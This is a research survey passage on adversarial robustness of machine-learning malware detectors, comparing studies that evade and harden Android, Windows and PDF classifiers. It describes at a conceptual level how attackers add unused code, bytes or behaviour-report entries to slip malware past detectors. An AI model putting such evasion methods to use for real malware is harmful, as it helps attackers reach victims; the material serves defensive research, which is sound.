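Pierazzi and colleagues describe the result of a real edit as

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where z is the program, T the edit and φ the computation of features. The original features are x, the change the attacker wanted is δ, and η contains the side-effect features, which change only because the program has to keep working. In the toy example, location access is a side effect of adding the map, and it pushes the score back from −1 to 1.

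Code added to real software may need other code to run, valid inputs for the functions it calls, and new names where the old ones clash. The same addition can have different side effects in two apps. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this process to the projection step in PGD. Clipping a colour value takes simple arithmetic, but no formula gives the nearest working program. Side effects can help or hinder the attacker, and Pierazzi and colleagues argue that nobody can generally calculate them in advance.

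They also prove that an attack on a program is possible only if an attack on its features is possible. Every program has some combination of features, so if no permitted combination gets past the detector, no permitted program will either. Feature-space tests can therefore show that a detector is safe, provided they allow every change that real edits can make and the search is thorough, but they can't show that it is vulnerable.

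An attack is certain to exist if the attacker can also produce every permitted change in features exactly, without side effects. This is roughly true of digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently. It is false for the toy app, which can't have a map without location access, yet the last row of the table is still a successful attack. In cases like this, the only way to find out whether an attack exists is to search through real edits.

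### Four constraints

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, any study of problem-space attacks should specify four things:

- Which edits can the attacker make? Their own attack only adds code, since removing code might remove the harmful behaviour. (It would fail against a detector in which extra features can only raise the score.)
- What behaviour must stay the same? No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run the same tests on both and compare the results.
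- Would the altered program look genuine to a person inspecting it? This often takes human judges. One study of disguised source code, for example, surveyed software developers.
- Would the changes survive preprocessing, meaning any clean-up before the detector computes its features? A clean-up tool might delete code that can never run or permissions that an app never uses.

The second and fourth constraints can conflict. Adding code that never runs doesn't change what a program does, but clean-up tools look for such code. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore made it hard for these tools to detect that their added code never runs. Such code can change static features but not dynamic ones, so their attack applies only to detectors that rely on static features.

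In the journal version, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* replaced the fourth constraint with "absent artifacts", meaning the edit should leave no telltale traces.

### Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs

The permitted edits depend heavily on the file format.

| Format | What an attacker can add | What is hard to remove or rewrite |
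|---|---|---|
| Windows executable | Bytes at the end or in unused space, and some descriptive data | Instructions and the data they use |
| Android package | Declarations, and code together with whatever it depends on | Names and function calls that other parts of the app refer to |
| PDF | Elements of the document's structure | Elements that carry out the attack |

A Windows executable contains instructions and data at fixed positions. Changing one byte of an instruction can make it invalid or give a function the wrong input. Bytes added at the end of the file don't change the program's behaviour or affect other features, but a clean-up tool can strip them. They may also have no effect on the detector. For example, MalConv, a neural network that classifies raw bytes, reads only up to a fixed length, so it doesn't process bytes added to the end of a longer file.

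Park and Yener describe an attack that changed only parts of Windows program files that should not affect how the programs run, but it still broke some that used the file format in unusual ways. An attacker can also replace instructions with equivalent ones, though this is easier with the program's source code.

An Android package is a compressed archive. Its manifest lists the app's components and the permissions it requests, and the rest is code and resources such as images. Adding a permission takes one line in the manifest. Adding code is harder because of its dependencies, and renaming a component requires changing every reference to it.

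PDFs are more flexible. A PDF is a tree of elements such as pages and fonts, and an attacker can remove elements as well as add them, with few side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues analysed a 2016 attack whose inventors checked that the altered files still opened in a PDF reader and showed their malicious network activity in a test environment. The attack revealed that the detectors relied heavily on whether a file contained font elements, which is a poor sign of malice. Removing that feature would weaken the attack, so the attack does not fully meet the fourth constraint.

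### Why a budget says little about programs

A yes-or-no feature can only change by 1, so limiting how much each feature can change, as is done with colour values in a picture, allows either no changes or any number of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) instead limited the number of changed features to 20 per app.

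The number of changed features is still a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because one edit can change many features at once. Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin hardened by design rather than by adversarial training, caps the weight of every feature so that an attacker has to change more of them. When Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both detectors, they had to change more features to fool Sec-SVM, but the altered apps differed little in size and other general statistics from those that fooled Drebin. They conclude that counting features had made Sec-SVM look more robust than it was.

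The four constraints replace the budget with a list of permitted edits and a set of tests that the altered program must pass. This describes a real attacker better, but it gives no single number for comparing studies, and the results depend on how strict the tests are.

### The Android experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. They trained both detectors, Drebin and Sec-SVM, on two thirds of the apps and tested them on the rest. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Drebin flagged 5,330 and Sec-SVM flagged 4,108. Sec-SVM therefore performed worse on unmodified apps, although the two detectors may also differ in how many benign apps they flag.

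The attacker in this experiment has full knowledge of the detector and adds code from benign apps to malicious apps that the detector had flagged. The altered app only has to score just below the detection threshold in the easier version, but well inside the range of benign apps in the harder one.

| Detector | Target score | Altered apps built without tool errors | Of these, classified as benign |
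|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Just below the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin | Typical of benign apps | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Typical of benign apps | 73.3% | 100% |

The reported 100% success rate leaves out apps that the software failed to build. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in a research tool, not to any limit on the attack. Counting these apps as failures gives success rates of 73% to 90%. Altering an app took less than two minutes on average and at most about 33 minutes.

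The evidence is weakest on whether the modified apps still behave as before. Pierazzi and colleagues argued that they must, because the added code never runs, but checked only that the apps could be installed and started on a simulated phone.

### Did the altered apps still work?

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran the published attack code on 100 malicious apps and tested the altered apps on a real phone. They had developed a rival attack, so they had an interest in finding faults, but they also repaired the older code and tested it again. Their strictest test checked whether the altered app still called the same Android functions as the original during four minutes of automated use. The table gives their results for apps altered to fool Drebin or Sec-SVM.

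| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without crashing | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Scano and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The four apps in the first row were built to fool Drebin, and the original code produced none for Sec-SVM. It is unclear why the code built most apps in the earlier study but so few here. One possible reason is that the tools it depends on have changed.

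The second row shows that added code can stop an app from working even if that code never runs, because Android checks code as it loads and rejected some of what the tool had added. Even after both repairs, about a third of the apps behaved differently from the originals. (The paper reports 32 successes in its table but 38 in its text.) The test may be slightly too strict, since Scano and colleagues blame all four failures of their own attack on the repackaging and monitoring tools.

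The repaired attack also had much larger side effects than originally estimated. It changed an average of 20.7 features for Drebin and 26.6 for Sec-SVM, compared with estimates of 5.0 and 13.3. The altered apps were 24% larger on average.

The re-test weakens the evidence from the first experiment but supports its main conclusion. Scano and colleagues' own attack made smaller edits and fooled both detectors every time, although it had to change more features for Sec-SVM (6.2 on average) than for Drebin (1.0). They also found that the side effects of such small edits on Drebin's features can be predicted, contrary to what Pierazzi and colleagues had expected.

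### Early training on altered features

Grosse and colleagues worked entirely with features. They trained neural networks on 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, described by 545,333 yes-or-no features. Their attack used gradients to choose features to add, one at a time. They let it add only features from the manifest because they reasoned that an extra line there would not interfere with the app. The attack made most networks misclassify 60% to 80% of the malicious apps they had previously caught.

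The attack's success depended heavily on which features the detector used. When Grosse and colleagues trained a detector only on manifest features, which an attacker can easily add to, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time.

For adversarial training, they added 20, 100 or 250 attacked examples as extra malware and trained a finished network a little further. In the best reported case, with 100 examples, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 67%. With 250, it rose to 79%. For another network, the rate fell only from 69% to 68%. A change of six points could easily be variation between training runs, because their main results also give a rate of 63% for a network with the same design and the same proportion of malware in training as the one that started at 73%.

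These figures don't show the consistent improvement that Grosse and colleagues report from retraining. But they are also weak evidence against adversarial training, because the experiment used only one small set of attacks instead of generating new ones at every training step. Grosse and colleagues themselves suggested repeating the process.

The study showed that neural networks with yes-or-no inputs can be easy to fool, even when an attacker can only add features. It reports no rebuilt apps, so it did not establish that the attacks would work on real ones. Pierazzi and colleagues add that a clean-up tool could find and delete permissions that an app requests but never uses.

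Training on altered features can also prepare a detector for the wrong attacks. In the toy example, the detector might learn to flag texting apps that have a map but no location access, which no attacker could build. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports that retraining on feature-space attacks did not make a detector robust enough against attacks on real programs, but retraining on altered programs worked well against attacks of the same kind.

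## Windows malware detectors: training on feasible and infeasible examples

Making a working variant of a Windows program can take more than an hour, while changing a list of its features takes a fraction of a second. Defenders would therefore save much computation if they could train detectors on infeasible examples, which match no working program. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) found that such examples barely improved a Windows malware detector's robustness. But the most robust detector in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) was trained on files that could no longer run. The two results are compatible if training examples have to resemble real attacks but don't have to work.

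### Cheap and realistic examples in three tasks

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained models on cheap, infeasible examples or on realistic ones, then attacked them realistically. They did this for three tasks:

- In text classification, the realistic attack replaces words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". The cheap attack changes single letters ("pKorly executed comedy").
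- Botnet detectors look for hijacked computers in statistics of network traffic. The cheap attack is PGD, which changes each statistic independently, even though the total number of bytes, for example, must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, adjusts related statistics together.
- For Windows malware, the cheap attack is PGD on the file's features. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the file itself. It breeds new variants from the most successful ones and runs each in an isolated test environment to check that it still works.

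The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task | Seconds per example, cheap / realistic | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.15 / 0.7 | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.15 / 0.7 | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.12 / 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 0.002 / 45.3 | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

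Training on unrealistic examples, which take less compute to generate, worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnets, partly for text and hardly at all for malware. For two other botnets, detectors scored 100% against attacks with either kind of training. However, a detector that flagged all traffic would also score 100%, because the attacker only tries to make botnet traffic look normal. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured performance on unattacked data with a score that doesn't depend on the detection threshold, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

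The malware detector was a random forest of 100 decision trees, which voted on each file using 24,222 of its features. Dyrmishi and colleagues made 1,500 examples with each attack, added them to the training data and retrained the detector once. They also tried MoEvA2, an attack that changes features while obeying some known rules of the file format. After retraining on MoEvA2 examples, the detector's accuracy under AIMED was 75.8%, compared with 75.4% when the examples were made with the rules switched off. Retraining on PGD examples led the detector to classify about six more of the 1,069 test files correctly.

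Raising the number of infeasible examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number of such examples doesn't help, adding more won't help either.

### Why the cheap examples failed for malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the changes that the attacks made. Cosine similarity measures whether two attacks moved an example in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same and 0 meaning unrelated. "Aggressiveness" measures how far an attack moved it:

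$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\text{distance from the original to the altered example}}{\text{distance from the original to the nearest example of the target class}}$$

If the nearest harmless program is 10 units from a malicious one and the attack moves the malicious one by 5, the aggressiveness is 0.5.

| Task | Cosine similarity of cheap and realistic changes | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic |
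|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

They argue that training on easily generated examples helps when those examples change the input in the same direction as realistic ones and by about the same amount. The easily generated malware examples differed from the realistic ones in both direction and amount.

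The first two rows don't fit this explanation well. The directions were equally similar for film reviews and botnets, and the distances were closer for film reviews, yet the easy-to-generate examples gave full protection only for botnets. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the letter changes covered a smaller range of possible examples than the synonyms did, which may be the more important factor for text.

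For malware, the size of the change alone could explain the failure, regardless of its direction. The PGD examples had moved only 2% of the way to the nearest harmless program, so they were almost copies of the original malware. Adding 6,000 near-copies would improve a detector little more than adding 1,500. A cosine similarity of 0.39 also means the directions are clearly related, since two random directions in a space of 24,222 features would have a similarity very close to 0.

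AIMED's average of 42.26 is doubtful. The published standard deviations are 629.34 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED. MoEvA2's few thousand distances average 0.02, so their standard deviation can't be that large, and the two standard deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files dominate AIMED's average, and its typical change was probably much smaller.

Two other features of the experiment favoured the realistic examples. First, a random forest has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network, and these might not have fooled the forest. This can't explain the failure of MoEvA2, which doesn't need gradients. Second, they used AIMED for both training and testing. In their text experiment, the protection extended to a second synonym attack, but they ran no such test for malware. The 95.2% may therefore be due as much to training on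 the same attack used in the test as to the realism of the examples.

A better test of training on infeasible examples would use changes as large as a real attack's, computed on the detector being trained. Lucas and colleagues' later work comes close to this.

### Why working variants take so long to make

Lucas and colleagues work with MalConv, the neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, a paper from 2023, trained it against three attacks that keep programs working:

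- Replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones, such as subtracting 4 for adding −4.
- Displacement moves blocks of instructions elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- Appending adds bytes to the end of the file, where they never run.

Appending takes about five seconds per file. The other two attacks take much longer, because a tool first has to turn the bytes back into instructions. They then go through the program one function at a time, generating equivalent versions of the code and keeping those that push the detector's internal representation of the bytes in the direction of the gradient. They may repeat the whole process up to 200 times.

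In earlier work, replacement took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One pass through the training data needs 55,000 batches with four altered files each, so at that rate it would take about 31 years on one machine.

Lucas and colleagues reduced the running time in three ways. They stopped each attack after at most ten rounds, since the first few have most of the effect. They fixed the cases that made some files extremely slow to process, which cut a five-round replacement attack from 2,116 seconds to 132. They also ran more than 140 attacks in parallel on thirteen servers. One pass through the data then took between one and ten days.

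Training against weak attacks helped protect the detector against a stronger one. Training against a single round of displacement, which took 28 seconds per file, lowered the displacement attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, even though the test attack could use up to 200 rounds. Training against ten rounds, which took 101 seconds per file, lowered it to 9%. Training on random displacements was much less effective, leaving the success rate at 78%, compared with 13% for gradient-guided displacements with the same number of rounds. By contrast, training on random shapes gave most of the protection against the rooftop objects that hid cars from LiDAR.

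### Training on files that no longer run

The 2023 paper also tested a shortcut called Greedy training. It finds the bytes that most influence the detector's output and replaces them with whatever values mislead it most. This breaks the program but avoids the analysis needed to keep it working. The resulting detectors were only slightly more robust and missed far more ordinary malware.

Lucas and colleagues improved the shortcut in 2024. Their version, GreedyBlock, works as follows:

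1. It picks one file from the batch and finds between one and five continuous blocks of bytes that matter most to the detector's answer. The blocks together make up at most 3% of the file.
2. It fills these blocks with random bytes.
3. It moves the detector's representation of those bytes in the direction that raises the loss, then chooses the real byte values closest to the result.
4. It repeats the third step up to ten times, or until the detector gives the wrong answer.

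Real displacement and appending attacks also put their misleading bytes in continuous blocks, whereas greedy training had scattered these bytes through the file. The new method also uses dropout, a standard technique that randomly blanks out some of the detector's inputs and internal values during training, so that the detector doesn't rely on just a few bytes.

The table combines results from both papers. The middle columns give the success rates of the three attacks, with displacement and appending allowed to enlarge the file by 5%. "Malware caught" is the share of unaltered malware detected at a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless files. The last column gives the published computing times, converted to days.

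| Training of MalConv | Replacement | Displacement | Appending | Malware caught | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Against replacement | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Against displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Against appending | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| Against all three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Greedy | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% | 2 days |
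| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training against one attack protected poorly against the others, as also happens in image classification. Training with GreedyBlock did better overall than training on working variants of all three kinds. It used a sixteenth of the computation and did not reduce the share of malware caught.

The title's "hours" makes training sound faster than it was, since it took 258 hours, or about 11 days, although some less robust GreedyBlock detectors took about a day. The saving is in total computation rather than waiting time, because the older figures add up the work of many parallel machines, while the 11 days is how long a single process ran.

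GreedyBlock's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 detectors with different settings, attacked all of them with the same 100 malicious files, and reported the most robust. The older detectors came from a much smaller pool, so some of GreedyBlock's advantage over them could be luck. GreedyBlock also used dropout and up to three passes through the data instead of one, so the comparison changed several things at once. All three test attacks follow the detector's gradients, so they might not expose gradient masking.

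Even so, the result shows that infeasible examples can protect against real attacks. The contrast between Greedy and GreedyBlock suggests that the form of the infeasible examples matters more than their number. This agrees with Dyrmishi and colleagues' advice to change the attacks used in training instead of generating more examples.

Both papers fix the false-positive rate before measuring anything else, and one failure shows why. When Lucas and colleagues trained against larger appending attacks in 2023, the share of malware caught at 0.1% false positives fell from 96% to 17%. The detector distinguished harmless files from malware so poorly that only a very high threshold for flagging files kept false positives at that rate. Malicious files then needed little alteration to score below the threshold, so attacks succeeded more often than before.

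Testing also takes a lot of computing. A full set of attacks took about 17 days of computing per detector in the earlier study, and attacking all 375 detectors took months. Lucas and colleagues therefore predicted robustness from measurements that take less computing, such as the success of appending attacks and the smoothness of the detector's gradients. The predictions had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full test results. Defenders could use them to choose which detectors to test fully.

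### AutoRobust: editing a program's behaviour

Other detectors rely on dynamic features. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a neural network from a widely used commercial antivirus product in *How to Train your Antivirus*. The network takes as input a report of a program's behaviour in an isolated test environment, including the files the program opened, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up.

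The AutoRobust method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here the agent edits reports and earns a reward for lowering the detector's malware score. At each step it chooses the type of edit, which of the report's 13 categories to edit, and how to produce the new text. An explanation tool can direct it to the entries that most influenced the detector.

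The agent may edit the report only in ways that an attacker could achieve by modifying the program. It can add entries of any kind, since a program can always do something extra, but it can't remove anything. It can also replace names, such as that of a file, but not system functions, because the program may need those specific functions. If it renames "malicious.exe" to "hello.exe", AutoRobust makes the same change everywhere in the report, including in any command that runs the file.

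In each of 15 rounds, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new agent to fool the current detector, then retrained the detector on a mix of original and edited reports. They started each agent from scratch because agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector. The final test used another new agent and reports that neither it nor the detector had been trained on.

| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 1,000 edits | Attack success, 2,000 edits |
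|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | Ordinary | 99.0% | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Malware or harmless | Gradient-based | 99.1% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Malware or harmless | AutoRobust | 99.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Which malware family | Ordinary | 98.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Which malware family | Gradient-based | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Which malware family | AutoRobust | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Even the smaller limit allows as many edits as an average report has entries, about 1,000. Ten edits were often enough to evade the ordinary detector. Gradient-based training barely helped. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues think this is because its changes often lead to reports that no attacker could or would produce.

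After AutoRobust training, the detector relied less on file names and more on the system functions a program looks up. This makes sense, because the agent could add functions but couldn't replace or remove existing ones.

AutoRobust is also a compromise between feasible and infeasible training. The agent edits the report rather than the program, so nobody runs a new program after each edit. Training took an average of 45 hours, whereas running every variant in the test environment for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked a handful of edits by intercepting the system calls of real programs, and the programs kept working. That is limited evidence, given how many Android apps stopped working in the *DroidBreaker* re-test after supposedly harmless edits. But if some edits are impossible in practice, the detector has only trained against a stronger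 attacker than it will meet.

### What the guarantee covers

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Suppose the agent's reward R is 1 if it fools the detector within the permitted number of edits and 0 if it fails. A detector is "p-robust" if the best possible agent, π*, fails with probability p:

$$\text{the detector is } p\text{-robust} \iff \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] = 1-p$$

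If the best possible agent gets 3 of every 100 malicious programs past the detector, the agent's expected reward is 0.03 and the detector is 0.97-robust.

This nearly restates the definition, and it applies only to the best possible agent, which reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find. A success rate of 0% therefore shows only that the trained agent failed, and a better one might succeed. The measured rate sets an upper limit on p, but a guarantee would need a lower limit. The result also covers only the listed edits, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the source code to remove telltale behaviour.

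The 17,600 malicious programs also came from only three families, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues chose because their malicious behaviour doesn't require an internet connection. It may be much easier to make a detector resistant to edits when it has only three families to recognise.

They report accuracy but not false positives. Harmless programs made up a third of the collection. If the test set had the same mix, a detector with 99.1% accuracy could have flagged anywhere from none to 2.7% of the harmless programs as malware. The upper figure is 27 times the false positive rate that Lucas and colleagues allowed.

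### Attributing malware to its authors

When an attack only changes bytes that a program doesn't use, one-step training is an option that needs less computation. *RoMA* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to attribution, the task of working out which hacking group wrote a piece of malware. A group might alter its malware to put the blame on another. The paper's collection has 6,360 files from 18 groups.

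The attacker may change unused parts of the file header, gaps between sections, a 1-kilobyte space inserted before the first section, and up to 100 kilobytes at the end of the file. RoMA stores 50 patterns of change for these positions. For each file, a small network chooses one pattern, and a single FGSM step adapts it to the file. The same gradient improves the stored pattern, so later files start from a better pattern. Meta adversarial training used stored patches in much the same way.

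Two additional losses make the detector treat clean and altered files alike. One pulls together the detector's internal representations of files from the same group, whether altered or not, and pushes different groups apart. The other penalises differences between the detector's predictions for a file and for its altered version.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 70 steps | Minutes |
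|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% | – |
| FGSM | 87.9% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 2,707 |
| FGSM, random start | 89.4% | 11.5% | 6.9% | 2,761 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 88.7% | 31.9% | 25.6% | 3,519 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 89.6% | 36.9% | 31.6% | 4,965 |
| RoMA | 91.0% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 2,379 |

Ordinary one-step training failed here, as it often does with images, and adding a random start didn't fix it. RoMA depended most on its stored patterns. Its accuracy under 50-step PGD fell to 14.2% without them, to 55.7% without the loss that groups representations, and only to 79.0% without the loss on predictions.

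These tests are too weak to confirm such a large gain from one-step training. Sun and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small damaging change, but all the adversarially trained models stayed at 84% or more, including those that PGD reduced to about 10%, so PGD was the only demanding test. Both attacks use gradients, so neither rules out gradient masking. It is also unclear why RoMA trained faster than plain FGSM, even though RoMA does more work on each file.

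### Robustness, false alarms, speed and upkeep

A detector on an ordinary computer has to be quick, raise few false alarms and cope with software that changes every month. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows detectors on all three. They trained every detector on the same files from 2017 or earlier, then tested it on files from the same period and on files from 2019 to 2022. They tested robustness on 5,000 programs, using attacks that need only the detector's output. Some replaced a few bytes in the header, while others inserted megabytes of content from harmless software.

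The table shows six of the detectors. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The robustness score is the average detection rate as the attacks grow larger. The times are for an ordinary processor and are calculated from the published speed scores.

| Detector | F1, same period | F1, later files | Robustness | Seconds per file |
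|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on hand-designed features (EMBER) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| BBDnn, reads the first 100 kilobytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| BBDnn, votes over fixed-size pieces | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| BBDnn, votes over copies with bytes deleted | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| ResNet18, treats the file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

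All six perform similarly on files from the training period but very differently on the other measures. The decision trees ranked first overall, and Ponte and colleagues conclude that features designed by experts are still useful. BBDnn seems robust partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and the content inserted in the test often lies beyond that point. An attacker who knew this could insert the content earlier.

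The voting methods have mathematical guarantees against small changes, but they made BBDnn less robust to these larger ones. An attacker can win many of the votes by inserting pieces of harmless software. Ponte and colleagues didn't attack these detectors directly because that would have taken too long, so a direct attack might do more damage.

Robustness scores also mean little without false-alarm rates. One version of BBDnn, which votes over copies of a file with some bytes blanked out, scored 0.62 for robustness. But its F1 on files from the training period was only 0.67, below the 0.70 or so that a detector would get by flagging every file in this test.

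Ponte and colleagues set the threshold for the six detectors that don't use voting to give 1% false positives, ten times the rate in Lucas and colleagues' tests. On a computer with 10,000 harmless programs, that would mean 100 false alarms instead of 10. The other 24 detectors decide by majority vote without such a threshold, so their false-positive rates vary.

Detectors need regular retraining because their performance drops on later files, although the size of the drop is uncertain, since malware authors can forge the dates in their files. Once the features are ready, the decision trees take four minutes to retrain. Ponte and colleagues left adversarially trained detectors out of the benchmark because they take too long to train. They cite 5.7 days for the fastest published method to make three passes through about half as much data. The best GreedyBlock detector took 11 days, and its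 developers would have to repeat much of that work, along with the robustness tests, whenever they updated it.

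## Malware detectors that added content cannot sway, compared with adversarial training

The easiest way to disguise a malicious program is usually to add harmless content to it. Adversarial training trains a detector on examples of such changes. Another approach is to build the detector so that additions can never lower its malware score. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) takes this approach with an Android detector called MalSets. In the paper's tests, no attack made MalSets miss an app it had previously detected, and it performed about as well on unaltered apps as an ordinary neural network. But the same design without the restriction did clearly better on unaltered apps, and the guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise code.

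### Adversarially trained Android detectors

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, re-tested three adversarially trained neural networks that use 10,000 yes-or-no features. AT-rFGSM trains against several FGSM steps, with the results rounded randomly to 0 or 1. AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA each train against a mixture of attacks, and PAD-SMA adds a second network to detect signs of an attack. The version of PAD-SMA discussed below classifies every suspicious app as malicious.

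Earlier tests were too easy for detectors to pass because they used ordinary rounding. A gradient attack might raise a feature from 0 to 0.3, but an app either has a feature or lacks it, and ordinary rounding would return the value to 0. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead sort the features by the size of the change and switch them one at a time until the detector labels the app harmless. On an undefended network, this raised the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 49% to 100%. Their own attack, σ-binary, combines this rounding with a search for the fewest changes.

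| Training | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | Attack success, up to 10 changes | Up to 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.1% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 1.1% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | 0.8% | 9.6% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 0.8% | 10.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

Adversarial training made the attacker change more features (the median rose from 4 to 30 for AT-MaxMA), but it rarely stopped an attacker who could change any number of them. PAD-SMA had previously kept over 83% accuracy against 15 attacks with no limit on how many features they changed. Its second network works well only against attackers who don't know about it, and those attackers succeeded 3.3% of the time.

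The main drawback of AT-MaxMA on clean apps is that it raises more false alarms. Among 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious, it would raise about 86 false alarms, compared with about 28 for the ordinary network. The attacks changed only features, and some of the resulting combinations may not correspond to any working app.

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, tested detectors with two attacks based on real edits to apps. PK-Greedy is the white-box attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, and EvadeDroid adds harmless code without knowing how the detector works. Bostani and colleagues trained over 1,000 detectors, some against these attacks and others against PGD or JSMA, which ignore whether an app could have the altered features. The table gives their neural networks' F1 on clean apps, out of 100, and how many percentage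 points more accurate they were under attack than an ordinary network. The "compact" features are a much smaller set of hand-picked permissions, function calls and similar items.

| Features | Trained against | Clean F1 | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Nothing | 88.9 | – | – |
| Drebin | PGD | 89.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Drebin | JSMA | 89.0 | 59.3 | 48.4 |
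| Drebin | PK-Greedy | 89.1 | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| Drebin | EvadeDroid | 90.4 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Compact | Nothing | 82.8 | – | – |
| Compact | PGD | 81.7 | 47.4 | 59.4 |
| Compact | JSMA | 81.5 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| Compact | PK-Greedy | 82.6 | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| Compact | EvadeDroid | 82.3 | 86.0 | 84.8 |

With Drebin features, training against one realistic attack gave almost no protection against the other, while training against the unrealistic JSMA helped against both. With the compact features, training against EvadeDroid worked best. The limit on changed features ranges from 50 to 90 across rows, so the comparison is only approximate.

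The neural networks lost little clean performance, unlike simpler detectors. On Drebin features, PGD training cut a linear detector's clean F1 from 86.1 to 72.6. Results could also be erratic. One decision tree's accuracy under PK-Greedy fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the limit on changes rose from 50 to 55, then climbed to 49.2% at a limit of 60.

Generating a realistic example took over 200 seconds. Bostani and colleagues cut the time to about one second by working out beforehand how each edit changes the features, but one pass through the data could still take about 15 hours.

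### PDF classifiers with provable properties

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, wanted a guarantee against every change of a certain kind, including changes that no known attack would find. One property they sought was that a malicious PDF stays flagged whatever an attacker inserts into any one main branch of its tree of elements. PDFs in their data had up to 42 of these branches. The branch that holds the pages has 1,195 yes-or-no features, so it alone allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations.

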